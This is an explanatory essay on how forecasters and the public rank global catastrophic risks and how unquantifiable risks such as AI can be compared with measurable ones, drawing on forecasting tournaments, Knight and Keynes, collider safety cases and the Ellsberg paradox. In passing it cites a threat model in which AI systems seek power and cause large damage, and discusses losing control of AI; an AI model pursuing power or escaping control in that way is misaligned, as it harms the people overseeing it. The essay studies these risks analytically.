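# Why forecasters and the public rank catastrophic risks differently, and how measurable risks can be compared with unmeasurable ones

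## The disagreement and the terms needed to follow it

A global catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that would severely harm people all over the world. Asteroids, nuclear war, climate change and artificial intelligence all compete for attention and money, and they are useful to compare because the evidence about them is so uneven. Astronomers can count asteroids. Nuclear war and climate change have partial records, and models that cover some of the problem. A catastrophe from artificial intelligence has no past cases and no model that specialists agree on. It is therefore an unquantifiable risk, meaning that nobody can derive its probability from a record or an accepted model, though people can still state a number for it.

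How people rank these hazards depends on who is asked and what they are asked, so the same people can give different rankings without contradicting themselves. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 specialists and skilled generalist forecasters spent several months estimating the chances of various disasters. In a post written with the institute, Hadshar reports that the generalists thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, but that AI was more likely to wipe humanity out. When they were asked after the tournament to divide a small extra sum among the hazards, they gave the most to AI, but when they divided a large budget from scratch, they gave the most to nuclear war.

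### Who is doing the ranking

The generalists in that tournament were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-run questions. The label comes from a series of tournaments, sponsored by the research arm of the US intelligence community from 2011 to 2015, in which competitors put probabilities on geopolitical events. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) describes how the winning team picked out its top performers each year and put them together in elite teams. After the first year it selected the top 2%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*. The group stayed highly accurate two years running, although one would expect it to slip back towards the average because some members had presumably been lucky.

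Good Judgment Inc, the company that now sells these forecasts, has since added new recruits. In *Superforecasters*, a white paper for the company, Karvetski (2021) compared 219 superforecasters with 14,179 users of a forecasting site that anyone can join, on 108 questions over six years. He used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. On a yes-or-no question, a perfect forecast scores 0, a 50/50 guess scores 0.5, and complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 2. On days when both groups forecast the same question, the superforecasters averaged 0.166 and the other users 0.259. The company has an interest in that result, but the result fits the earlier academic work.

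The questions in Karvetski's comparison stayed open for 214 days on average, so superforecasters have shown skill at predicting things like elections and economic policy some months ahead. Perhaps the same habits help with forecasts for 2100, but nobody has a track record at forecasting that far ahead. The early evidence is not encouraging. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no clear relation between accuracy on the tournament's first resolved questions and views about long-run risk.

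A domain expert is a specialist in one hazard, such as nuclear policy or AI. Experts are identified by their publications and work history rather than their forecasting record, and a nuclear strategist has no special standing on asteroids. The tournament's experts volunteered for months of argument with strangers, so they may not be typical of their fields. The public is everyone else, and usually answers these questions in a survey, without months to think or a team to argue with.

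The gaps between these groups may have different causes. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found the specialists more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI. The two groups came closest on nuclear war, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. In an interview published as *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, put the gap between the two groups at about sixfold for extinction from any cause and about twofold for catastrophe. The public is a separate case because its estimates can change enormously with the format of the question. There is also a gap within individuals, between what they think likely and what they would pay to prevent.

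### What counts as the disaster

In the forecasting studies, a global catastrophe means that more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. With about eight billion people alive, that is more than 800 million deaths. In the 2022 tournament, extinction means that the human population falls below 5,000, so the term includes cases where a few people survive but too few to carry on much of a civilisation.

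Any hazard that reduces humanity from eight billion to under 5,000 by 2100 must first kill 10% of people. So for a given hazard and a date within this century, extinction cannot be more likely than catastrophe. But the order of hazards can differ between the two lists. A hazard that could quite easily kill a tenth of humanity, but would almost always leave survivors, can rank first for catastrophe and well down the list for extinction. This is how the superforecasters could rank nuclear war first for catastrophe and AI first for extinction.

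An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future prospects. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definition included outcomes that permanently and drastically reduce the potential of intelligent life from Earth. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential".

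The term "existential catastrophe" includes some outcomes that people survive because these seem comparably bad to extinction. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives three examples. A nuclear war or pandemic could leave a small population at subsistence level that never rebuilds an advanced civilisation. A totalitarian regime could use new technology to take permanent control of the world. Extreme climate change could permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support, without bringing extinction any closer.

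The wider definition is harder to apply because someone has to judge whether an outcome is permanent. Greaves points out that an observer shortly after a global takeover could not be certain it would last. Deaths over five years are much easier to count, so they suit a forecasting question better, even if they are only part of what people fear.

The wider definition leaves out some events that the narrower ones include. A pandemic that killed a billion people, but from which the world recovered within a few generations, would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. A permanent world dictatorship that took power with little bloodshed would be the reverse. Congress added different definitions to the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* in 2022. There, "existential risk" covers only human extinction, and "global catastrophic risk" covers events that would significantly harm or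 set back civilisation worldwide, with no minimum number of deaths.

Comparing probabilities that rest on different definitions can be misleading. Suppose Anna gives a 2% chance of extinction this century and a further 6% chance of some other permanent collapse, so her figure for existential catastrophe is 8%. Ben gives a 3% chance of extinction. Readers of a headline that compared 8% with 3% would think Anna was more worried about human survival than Ben, even though she thinks extinction is less likely than he does.

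This problem arises in real comparisons, such as Hadshar's of the tournament's AI forecasts with several earlier estimates. Ord's estimate is for the loss of humanity's potential by 2120. One by Bostrom and Anders Sandberg is for superintelligent AI killing a billion people by 2100. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate covers the period to 2070, and one of its steps involves AI systems seeking power in ways that do, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage. Hadshar warns that Ord's figures are "not directly comparable" with the tournament's, and the same caution applies to most collections of such estimates.

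How much forecasters disagree can depend as much on the time horizon as on the outcome. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, AI sceptics and concerned forecasters differed by roughly 20 percentage points on the probability of existential catastrophe, but by 10 points on the probability of a broader set of severe harms over the next thousand years.

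A definition can also settle part of the ranking in advance. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of how researchers study existential risk, argues that abstract definitions often mask moral and empirical assumptions that affect which risks come first. Suppose, for example, that someone expects climate change to kill hundreds of millions of people over a century but leave civilisation standing. The deaths might never reach the tournament's threshold for catastrophe, which is 10% of humanity within five years. Climate change would also fall outside Ord's definition, because the loss would not be permanent. Under the American wording, the same forecast would very likely qualify.

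### Two things a probability can mean

A frequency is the share of cases in which something happens. If a commuter's bus has been late on 30 of the last 200 mornings, the frequency of lateness is 15%, and anyone with the same record will get the same answer. When people use the past frequency of a class of events to predict the next case, they call it a base rate.

A credence is one person's degree of belief. For example, someone who makes an offer on a house may be 70% confident that the seller will accept. The buyer has no record of repeated offers to count, but can still have good reasons for the number, such as how long the house has stood empty. A friend who knows the same facts might reasonably say 50%.

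Most forecasts combine counts of past events with judgement. The buyer may know how often sellers in that town accept a first offer, and then adjust for this particular seller. Asteroid forecasts rely mostly on counts, while AI forecasts rely almost entirely on judgement because people disagree about which past events are similar enough to include.

A person's credences can still be checked if the person states many of them. About 70% of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance happen. Karvetski found that the superforecasters' stated probabilities differed from the actual rates by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 6.8 points for users of the open site. The open site's users did especially poorly with small chances. Outcomes to which they gave an average chance of 0.4% happened 6.5% of the time.

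That last result matters for catastrophes because nearly all the probabilities are small. A forecaster who says 0.4% when the true probability is 6.5% is wrong by a factor of sixteen, but it takes many resolved questions to detect the error. There will never be such a set of resolved questions for human extinction. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of low-probability events, and that the tournament's figures might be too high or too low.

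### From likelihood to priority

The simplest way to combine how likely a hazard is with how bad it would be is expected loss, the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. With two invented hazards:

Hazard A: 1 in 100 × 2 million deaths = 20,000 expected deaths  
Hazard B: 1 in 10,000 × 800 million deaths = 80,000 expected deaths

B is a hundred times less likely than A but has four times the expected loss. Two people who agree on all the facts will rank them differently if one goes by likelihood, which puts A first, and the other by expected loss, which puts B first.

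The figure for harm in this calculation depends on people's values. Extinction would kill about eight billion people and prevent every later generation from existing. Greaves notes that premature extinction looks enormously bad if one judges outcomes by the total welfare of everyone who ever lives. The implications of "person-affecting" views, which judge how bad an outcome is by its effects on particular people, are less clear. Two forecasters who agree on every probability could therefore still disagree widely about expected loss.

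Worry is a separate concept. Pollsters often ask people how worried they are about a hazard, and the answer probably depends partly on how likely and how severe they think it is. It may also depend on how soon they expect the harm, or whether they trust anyone to deal with it. Someone can be very worried about a danger they think has a 1% chance of happening, and still not want to spend more on it because they think the money would achieve nothing.

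A risk's priority, meaning its place in the order of attention or spending, depends on how likely the event is, how bad it would be, how much an extra unit of money would lower the risk, and how much people already spend on it. Current spending matters because people tend to take the cheapest and most effective measures first, so later money usually achieves less. Hadshar argues that if nothing can reduce the risk from AI, the size of that risk does not matter when choosing where to spend.

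The more likely of two risks can rightly get less new funding, as an invented example shows. Two hazards would each kill a million people. The first has a 2% chance of happening this century, and governments already spend billions a year on it. Another $100 million would reduce the chance to 1.999%, saving 10 lives in expectation (a million times 0.001%). The second has only a 0.5% chance, and almost nobody works on it. The same $100 million would reduce that chance to 0.4%, saving 1,000 lives in expectation. The new money should go to the second hazard, although the first is four times as likely. Probability still limits how much risk a programme can remove, but neither hazard in this example is close to that limit.

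The first hazard might still deserve the larger total budget. If all spending stopped, the cheap and effective measures against it would lapse, and a planner starting from nothing might well fund those first. The tournament's two money questions differed in the same way. One asked forecasters to allocate an additional $10,000, and the other asked them to divide $50 billion in an imagined world where nobody was yet spending on these risks. Hadshar suggests that the superforecasters may have seen AI as underfunded at the margin, while still thinking that nuclear risk should receive more in total.

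## What it means for a risk to be unquantifiable

Ranking hazards by expected loss requires a probability for each one. Nobody can derive one for AI, and people disagree about whether this means no meaningful probability exists or only that the available estimates are poor. Economists and philosophers had much the same argument about business and war a century ago.

### Risk, uncertainty and the need to act

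The distinction between risk and uncertainty comes from an attempt to explain business profits. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) argued that if firms knew the chance of every outcome, they could treat their losses as a fixed cost, as an insurer does, and competition would leave them no profit. He concluded that profit must come from chances nobody can measure. He used "risk" for measurable uncertainty and reserved "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable kind.

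Frank Knight described three ways of arriving at a probability. Anyone can calculate that a perfect die has a one-in-six chance of landing on a given face, without throwing it. To find the chance that a building will burn, an insurer has to count how many similar buildings have burned. A manufacturer thinking of enlarging a factory can do neither and has to make an estimate, because the situation is "so entirely unique" that there are too few others like it to count.

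Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, made a similar distinction. Roulette was not uncertain in his sense, and even the weather was only moderately so. His examples of real uncertainty, about which he wrote "We simply do not know," included the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead.

Governments in 1937 still had to decide whether to rearm, and that decision depended on how likely they thought a war was. The subjectivist view of probability starts from this need to act. Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy developed it separately in the 1920s and 1930s, and the American statistician Leonard Savage built a full theory of decision on it in 1954. They held that a probability is a credence, a person's degree of belief, which can be inferred from the bets that person would accept. Suppose Maria would pay up to 30 cents for a ticket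 that pays $1 if a war starts this year. Her probability of war is then 30%, even if she has no record of how often wars have started in the past.

Maria's odds do have to be consistent with each other. If she would also pay 80 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if no war starts, someone can sell her both tickets for $1.10, and she will lose 10 cents whatever happens. She can avoid such certain losses only if her beliefs obey the laws of probability. Savage derived the same laws in a different way, by showing that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if they had a probability for every event and a value for every outcome. Many people violate those conditions when the odds are unknown, as in the Ellsberg paradox.

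Knight imagined two men drawing from an urn of red and black balls. One knows that three-quarters of the balls are red, and the other knows only that the urn contains both colours. Knight accepted that if the second man has to bet, he must act as if the chances were equal. Keynes similarly thought that the need to decide makes people behave as if they had calculated probabilities, but he warned that views with so flimsy a foundation can change suddenly and violently.

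The subjectivists are right that people still need to have odds when they lack data. But consistency is a weak test of those odds, because someone who gives human extinction from AI a 0.01% chance and someone who gives it 50% can both pass. Knight was right to care about the basis for a number. He also saw that people act on both their opinion and their confidence in it. He called the difference between counted and estimated probabilities "a matter of degree only", because no two buildings are exactly alike and almost every judgement has some basis for comparison.

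A decision usually reveals less about someone's beliefs than a bet does. Suppose a government could spend $1 billion to halve the chance of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. The spending reduces expected loss by more than $1 billion if the chance of disaster is above 0.02%. A government that refuses acts as if the chance were lower than that, or as if the measure would not work. It does not need to decide whether the chance is 0.01% or one in a billion. A rough range is enough for many decisions, and ignorance is a serious problem mainly when the range includes the point where the decision would change.

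### Four things that can be missing

People call a risk unquantifiable for at least four reasons. There may be no past cases to count. There may be no model that specialists accept, so nobody can calculate the probability from known mechanisms. Forecasts may take too long to score, so nobody can learn whose to trust. Or the probability may depend on what people do after they hear an estimate of it.

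| | Past cases | Agreed model | Forecasts that people can score in time | Dependence on people's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | Thousands of small impacts, but no global catastrophe in recorded history | Strong for orbits and impact energy, weaker for the famine that might follow | Paths of known asteroids and rates of small impacts | Low, until someone finds an asteroid on course to hit |
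| Nuclear war | One war in which a country used nuclear weapons, plus crises and false alarms | Good for the blast, none for how leaders would behave | Short-run questions, where the answer is nearly always no | High |
| Climate change | Warming is under way, but has not caused deaths on the scale of a global catastrophe | Good for global temperature, poor for deaths | Temperatures over years and decades | High, but forecasters can make a separate forecast for each path of emissions |
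| AI | None, only loose analogies | None | Progress in what AI can do, but not extinction | High, with no clear baseline |

AI is the hardest of these hazards to quantify overall, but the others can't be fully quantified either. Nuclear war is arguably closer to AI than to asteroids in this respect, because the chance of a war depends on decisions that nobody can model well.

Asteroid impacts are the easiest catastrophic risk to quantify. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) explain that researchers work out how the frequency of impacts varies with their energy, then extend that relationship to larger impacts that nobody has seen. To estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe, researchers use data from nuclear weapons tests and some assumptions about how much dust would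 darken the sky. The method works because an asteroid is a purely physical system. Even so, the harvest failures and deaths that would follow darkened skies are less certain than the asteroids' orbits.

A model can be good enough for one question but useless for another. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives the example of climate modelling. Global averages may be enough to answer some questions, but judging how well future generations will live requires predictions of local changes in temperature and rainfall. Deaths are harder still to predict, since they depend on things like trade and migration. Climate change is therefore much easier to quantify as a physical process than as a global catastrophe.

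Risks can also be hard to quantify because people respond to them. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, governments would try to deflect it, but astronomers could still usefully estimate the chance of impact if nobody intervened. Nuclear war has no equivalent baseline, because leaders who think war is likely may back down or strike first.

A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that there is no neutral case in which AI progresses without any work on control, because companies have to do some of that work to make their products do what customers want. The reader concluded that probabilities of extinction from AI are therefore useless, which seems too strong. Forecasters can give one probability assuming governments pass no new laws and another assuming they require, say, outside testing. Those two numbers would be more useful for policy than a single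 overall figure, although they would still rest on judgement.

### The case against using AI extinction probabilities in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using probability forecasts of unique events, though they don't object in principle to making such forecasts and accept that they may help companies. They start from the liberal principle that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that restricted the open release of AI models, for example, would disadvantage people who benefit from them and would owe those people an explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic by induction, deduction, or a record of good judgement, and that none of these works for extinction caused by AI.

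Induction means reasoning from past cases. An insurer's estimate of a driver's risk might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers the insurer compares, which is good enough for setting premiums. Choosing past cases is harder for political events. The psychologist Philip Tetlock pointed out that a forecaster estimating whether Greece would leave the euro could have looked at failed negotiations, countries leaving international agreements, or forced currency conversions. To estimate the risk from AI, people have looked at animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

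Deduction means calculating a probability from a model. For example, in a Sherlock Holmes story, a thief is looking for a jewel hidden in one of six busts. Because Holmes understands exactly what the thief is doing, he can work out that the chance of catching him at the next house is two-thirds. Nobody understands AI development that well. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it must match the human brain, but their estimates depend on uncertain assumptions about the brain and don't address whether people would keep control of the AI.

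The remaining way to estimate such risks is by judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor note that in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a fairly high estimate from the AI experts and a fairly low one from the superforecasters differed by at least a factor of 100. They argue that track records cannot settle whom to believe about rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take about a trillion forecasts for the Brier score to show reliably that the first forecaster is better. A logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, would need about a hundred million.

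Whether this kind of exaggeration can be detected from the data depends on the mix of questions. The paper concludes that nobody can detect it, but in its example only one question in a hundred is about a rare event. A test made up entirely of rare events would need far fewer questions. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 500 unrelated events and none of them happens, the forecaster has almost certainly been too pessimistic, because the chance of that result would be 0.7% if the forecasts were right. Telling 0.01% from one in a million would take tens of thousands of questions, which is impractical but far fewer than a trillion.

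Their other objection to track records is harder to answer. Skill at forecasting other rare events might not carry over to AI extinction, just as an excellent record on elections would give us little reason to believe someone who announced that aliens would land within a year.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to work on it, and people who worry about extinction may be more drawn to forecasting. Some scoring rules also encourage higher estimates. For example, the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think people who want to restrict AI have the burden of proof.

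Their argument depends heavily on this burden of proof. A government that refuses to use a probability still has to decide whether to restrict AI, and leaving it unrestricted is the right choice only if the danger is low enough or the restrictions would not help. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense for a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Another reader of the essay asked why governments should not also check that their policies make sense if the risk is high. The reader also questioned how Narayanan and Kapoor could be so sure that restricting AI would probably increase the risk, a claim they promised to argue for later. They can still say that freedom should be the default when reasonable people disagree. That is a defensible political principle for deciding who should bear the harm from a mistake, but it doesn't help estimate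 how likely extinction is.

It is also hard to criticise other people's estimates without making one's own. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said that her estimate of a 15% chance of AI doom made her an optimist. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that this was about a thousand times higher than they would call optimistic, which implies a threshold of about 0.015%.

People who distrust probability estimates can still use them to explain a disagreement. Aird's (2020) public database of existential risk estimates lists Ord's figure of about 10% for existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120, and a reply by James Fodor, who put the risk at 0.05%. Fodor said nobody had enough information to make sensible estimates, but gave his own to show how far he disagreed with Ord. If both had just called the risk "unlikely", readers could have missed the 200-fold difference.

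Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case against treating a median forecast as a measurement, but they do much less to show that governments can manage without any range of probabilities.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

A good model would not get rid of judgement altogether, because someone would still have to judge whether the model was right. Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe. Ord and colleagues point out that this is only the chance if their argument is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, the overall probability is:

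P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. Then:

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001001

The answer is just over one in a million, a thousand times higher than the physicists' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that they made a mistake.

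One in a thousand is not an especially pessimistic estimate of the chance of serious error. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of medical journals suggesting that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though lives depend on getting them right.

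An argument can fail because of its theory, its model or its arithmetic. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin wrongly calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb yielded 15. They understood the relevant physics but had left an important reaction out of their model. Ord and colleagues suggest estimating the chance of each kind of failure separately, which is easier than guessing how likely the whole argument is to fail.

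The chance of catastrophe if the argument is wrong, P(X|not A), is the hardest number to estimate. If it were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the overall probability in the example would be only about two in a billion. If the argument is flawed, we are left with whatever probability we would have assigned without it, which is a credence and need not be high. So even a hazard with a detailed model has an unquantifiable part, and that part matters most when the calculated probability is tiny.

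Errors in a calculation could make the true risk lower as well as higher. These possibilities may offset each other when the calculated probability is moderate, but a probability of one in a billion can rise much further than it can fall. Ord and colleagues also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and people should take the physicists' figure at face value, the overall probability would still be about one in ten million, a hundred times the original figure.

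The same caution applies to calculations from historical records. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* describes an attempt to fit 111 types of probability distribution to war deaths between 1816 and 2014. The resulting estimates of the annual chance of a war causing extinction were astronomically low, but they depend on future wars being like past ones. The chance that new weapons would break the pattern could easily be larger than the calculated figure.

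Correcting for model error does not always change the ranking, though. Suppose one hazard has a calculated chance of one in a million and forecasters put another at 0.4%. With the same two one-in-a-thousand figures, the correction doubles the first chance to two in a million, and the second hazard would still be about 2,000 times more likely.

### The safety of particle colliders

Physicists faced this problem when Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York prepared to run its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. One worry was that the machine might produce a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would turn the matter around it into more of the same until it consumed the Earth. They had theoretical reasons to think this was impossible. They also had evidence from cosmic rays, which have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the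 Moon or visibly converting stars. Two groups used this evidence to calculate upper limits on the risk.

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, argued that these limits were much less reassuring than the groups had claimed. With six billion people alive, one group's main limit of 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten-year life allowed for up to 120 expected deaths. The other group's most cautious limit, 1 in 100,000, allowed for up to 60,000. Kent calculated that the risk should be no higher than about one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵) per year to be consistent with how governments regulate radiation, even if future generations were given no weight.

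An upper limit also differs from an estimate, because the true risk could be far below it, or even zero. The cosmic ray evidence alone could not show that it was. The first group had said that its result made the collider safe to run for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that over that period the limit would be consistent with a high chance of destroying the Earth. The second group had described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew its reassurances after Kent's criticism. It still thought that the theoretical arguments were enough by themselves. Kent said that position might be defensible, but noted that the group had first made a different case to the public.

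Kent argued that the limits were too weak even if they were correct, while Ord and colleagues doubted the calculation itself. The first group's argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of a mistake somewhere would be roughly 0.3%, far higher than the risk the group was trying to rule out.

The safety case turned out to have a gap. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be here to notice if it had been destroyed. After correcting for this, they put the annual risk below one in a trillion. The people relying on the safety report had not known about the flaw, though it had not hidden a large danger.

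The later safety case for the Large Hadron Collider, at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, was stronger because three arguments would all have to fail before there was any danger. The worry this time was black holes. First, physicists argued that any tiny black hole would quickly evaporate. Second, if it did not, it should keep an electric charge, and then the evidence from cosmic rays would apply. Third, if it was both stable and neutral, either it would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will naturally last, or similar black holes would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

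Ord and colleagues thought even this left too much unexamined. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety case had a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, then the chance of disaster if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no argument for a figure that low. A physicist convinced by the theory might have put the chance far lower, but that would also have been a judgement.

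### How an assumption became a headline

Some risk figures have no calculation behind them. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance came out slightly lower. Kent could not see how any meaningful calculation could have produced that figure. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked on the bomb, suggested through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". Bethe also thought the figure was far too large.

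The Stern Review, a 2006 report for the British government on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year, or about 9.5% over a century. The review counted future people the same as present people, but it gave less weight to harm in the distant future because humanity might no longer exist by then. The 0.1% figure was an input to its economic model, and the review did not try to measure the risk.

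Sandman (2016), in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*, traced how others reported the Stern Review's figure of a 0.1% annual chance of extinction. Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* that the review had "suggested" the figure. A large quotation in their report called it an "estimate" and said that, if it was correct, a typical person was over five times likelier to die in an extinction event than in a car crash. Elsewhere the report made clear that nobody could estimate the annual risk robustly. *The Atlantic* built an article around the comparison but left out the condition that the estimate be correct.

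*Don't Worry About Car Crashes, You're Just Going to Die* (Geier, 2016) repeated the comparison for readers of *Fortune* on 4 May. Its car-crash figure came from real statistics. An American had a 1 in 9,395 chance of dying in a crash in any given year, or about 1 in 120 over a lifetime. Putting that figure beside the one for the other risk made the two look equally well founded.

After a critic on Tumblr pointed out the mistake, the Global Priorities Project, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' organisation, published a correction and got *The Atlantic* to change its article. The magazine's correction misstated the number as .01, which is ten times too high. In July, an article from the IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, still used the 0.1% figure for the same comparison. Aird later left that figure out of the database because Stern had not meant it as an estimate.

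Sandman thought this kind of mistake was fairly common. In 2004 an economist at the US Centers for Disease Control put assumptions about a mild flu pandemic into a computer program and got a figure of 2 to 7.4 million deaths. News organisations widely reported this as the agency's prediction for bird flu.

Numbers intended as estimates can also change when others repeat them. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) criticised the head of alignment science at Anthropic for saying there was a more than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone "within the next decade". A few lines later, the article gave the deadline as 2030, which cut the period by more than half.

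## Rules for ranking known odds against unknown odds

A probability does not show how much evidence supports it. An insurer may put one risk at 1% after counting thousands of cases, while a forecaster puts another at 1% on a hunch. Anyone who ranks hazards by expected loss will treat the two estimates alike. Many people would rather not, and economists have argued since the 1960s about whether this reluctance is a mistake.

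### The Ellsberg paradox

The argument began with a puzzle about urns that Ellsberg (1961) described in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls, each red or black, in an unknown mix. Nadia will win $100 if she draws a red ball, and she chooses to draw from the urn with the known mix. The winning colour then changes to black, and she chooses the same urn again.

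No probability fits both of her choices. If she prefers the known urn when red wins, she must think the chance of red in the other urn is below 50%, and if she also prefers it when black wins, she must think the same about black. But every ball is red or black, so the two chances must add up to 100%.

A better-known version uses one urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Both times they choose the bet whose odds they know. If r, b and y are the chances of drawing each colour, preferring red to black requires r > b, but preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" requires b + y > r + y, which means b > r.

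Economists use the term ambiguity aversion for a preference for known odds over unknown odds, other things equal. Daniel Ellsberg, then a military analyst at the RAND Corporation, presented several leading decision theorists with choices between the two. Leonard Savage made choices that his own theory rules out, and stood by them. Ellsberg thought such people acted as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates, without actually expecting the worst.

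Nadia is arguably wrong to avoid the unknown urn. If she can choose which colour to bet on, she can toss a coin to decide, which gives her a 50% chance of winning whatever the mix. This argument does not help much with catastrophes, because nobody gets to choose which side of the bet to take.

People may also prefer the known urn because they suspect a trick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes a theory that people treat the odds as something another person could manipulate, which is sensible when a stranger offers a bet. If that is the main reason, we can learn little from their choices about how to treat asteroids, since nobody is manipulating their orbits.

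### Ranking with ranges

Some philosophers and statisticians conclude that Nadia need not give the unknown urn a single probability. She could use an imprecise probability, which is a range or set of probabilities used when the evidence does not single one out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee whose members each hold one exact opinion. For the urn of 90 balls, every member would put the chance of red at one in three, but their figures for black would range from zero to two in three.

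Two risks can be ranked without exact numbers if every member of the committee puts the same one higher. The easiest case is when the ranges do not overlap. Suppose the chance of extinction by 2100 is 1 in a million (0.0001%) from asteroids, between 0.001% and 0.5% from nuclear war, and between 0.01% and 10% from AI. These figures are invented to compare the rules. The lowest figure for nuclear war is ten times the figure for asteroids, and the lowest figure for AI is a hundred times as high. Asteroids are therefore the smallest risk, however uncertain the other two are. Nuclear war and AI can't be ranked this way because their ranges overlap between 0.01% and 0.5%.

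Decision theorists call this test interval dominance. It often leaves many options undecided, as Troffaes (2007) showed in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* by comparing six bets on a coin whose chance of heads was somewhere between 28% and 70%. One bet paid 2.35 whatever happened. Another paid 0.5 on heads and 3 on tails, so its average payout was at most 2.30, less than the sure payment. Interval dominance eliminated only that bet, leaving five. A stricter test, which keeps a bet only if it is the best choice for at least one probability in the range, left three.

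Being unable to rank two risks is different from thinking they are equal. If the risks from nuclear war and AI were exactly equal, a small increase in either would make it the larger one. With ranges this wide, a small increase in either would still leave us unable to rank them.

A useful range of probabilities has to exclude some values, even if that leaves room for someone to object. Someone who starts with a range of 0 to 100% for a hypothesis will usually still have that range after seeing evidence, because it includes starting probabilities so close to 0 or 100% that the evidence barely changes them. Choosing where the range should end takes judgement.

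### Four ways to spend one budget

A risk's priority also depends on how much money can reduce it. Suppose a fixed budget would remove half of the asteroid risk, or 1% of the nuclear risk, or 0.1% of the AI risk. Multiplying each risk by the share removed gives the benefit:

| | Extinction risk by 2100 | Share removed | Benefit | Benefit in chances per 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | 1 in a million | 50% | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 |
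| Nuclear war | 0.001% to 0.5% | 1% | 1 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 to 500 |
| AI | 0.01% to 10% | 0.1% | 1 × 10⁻⁷ to 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 1,000 |

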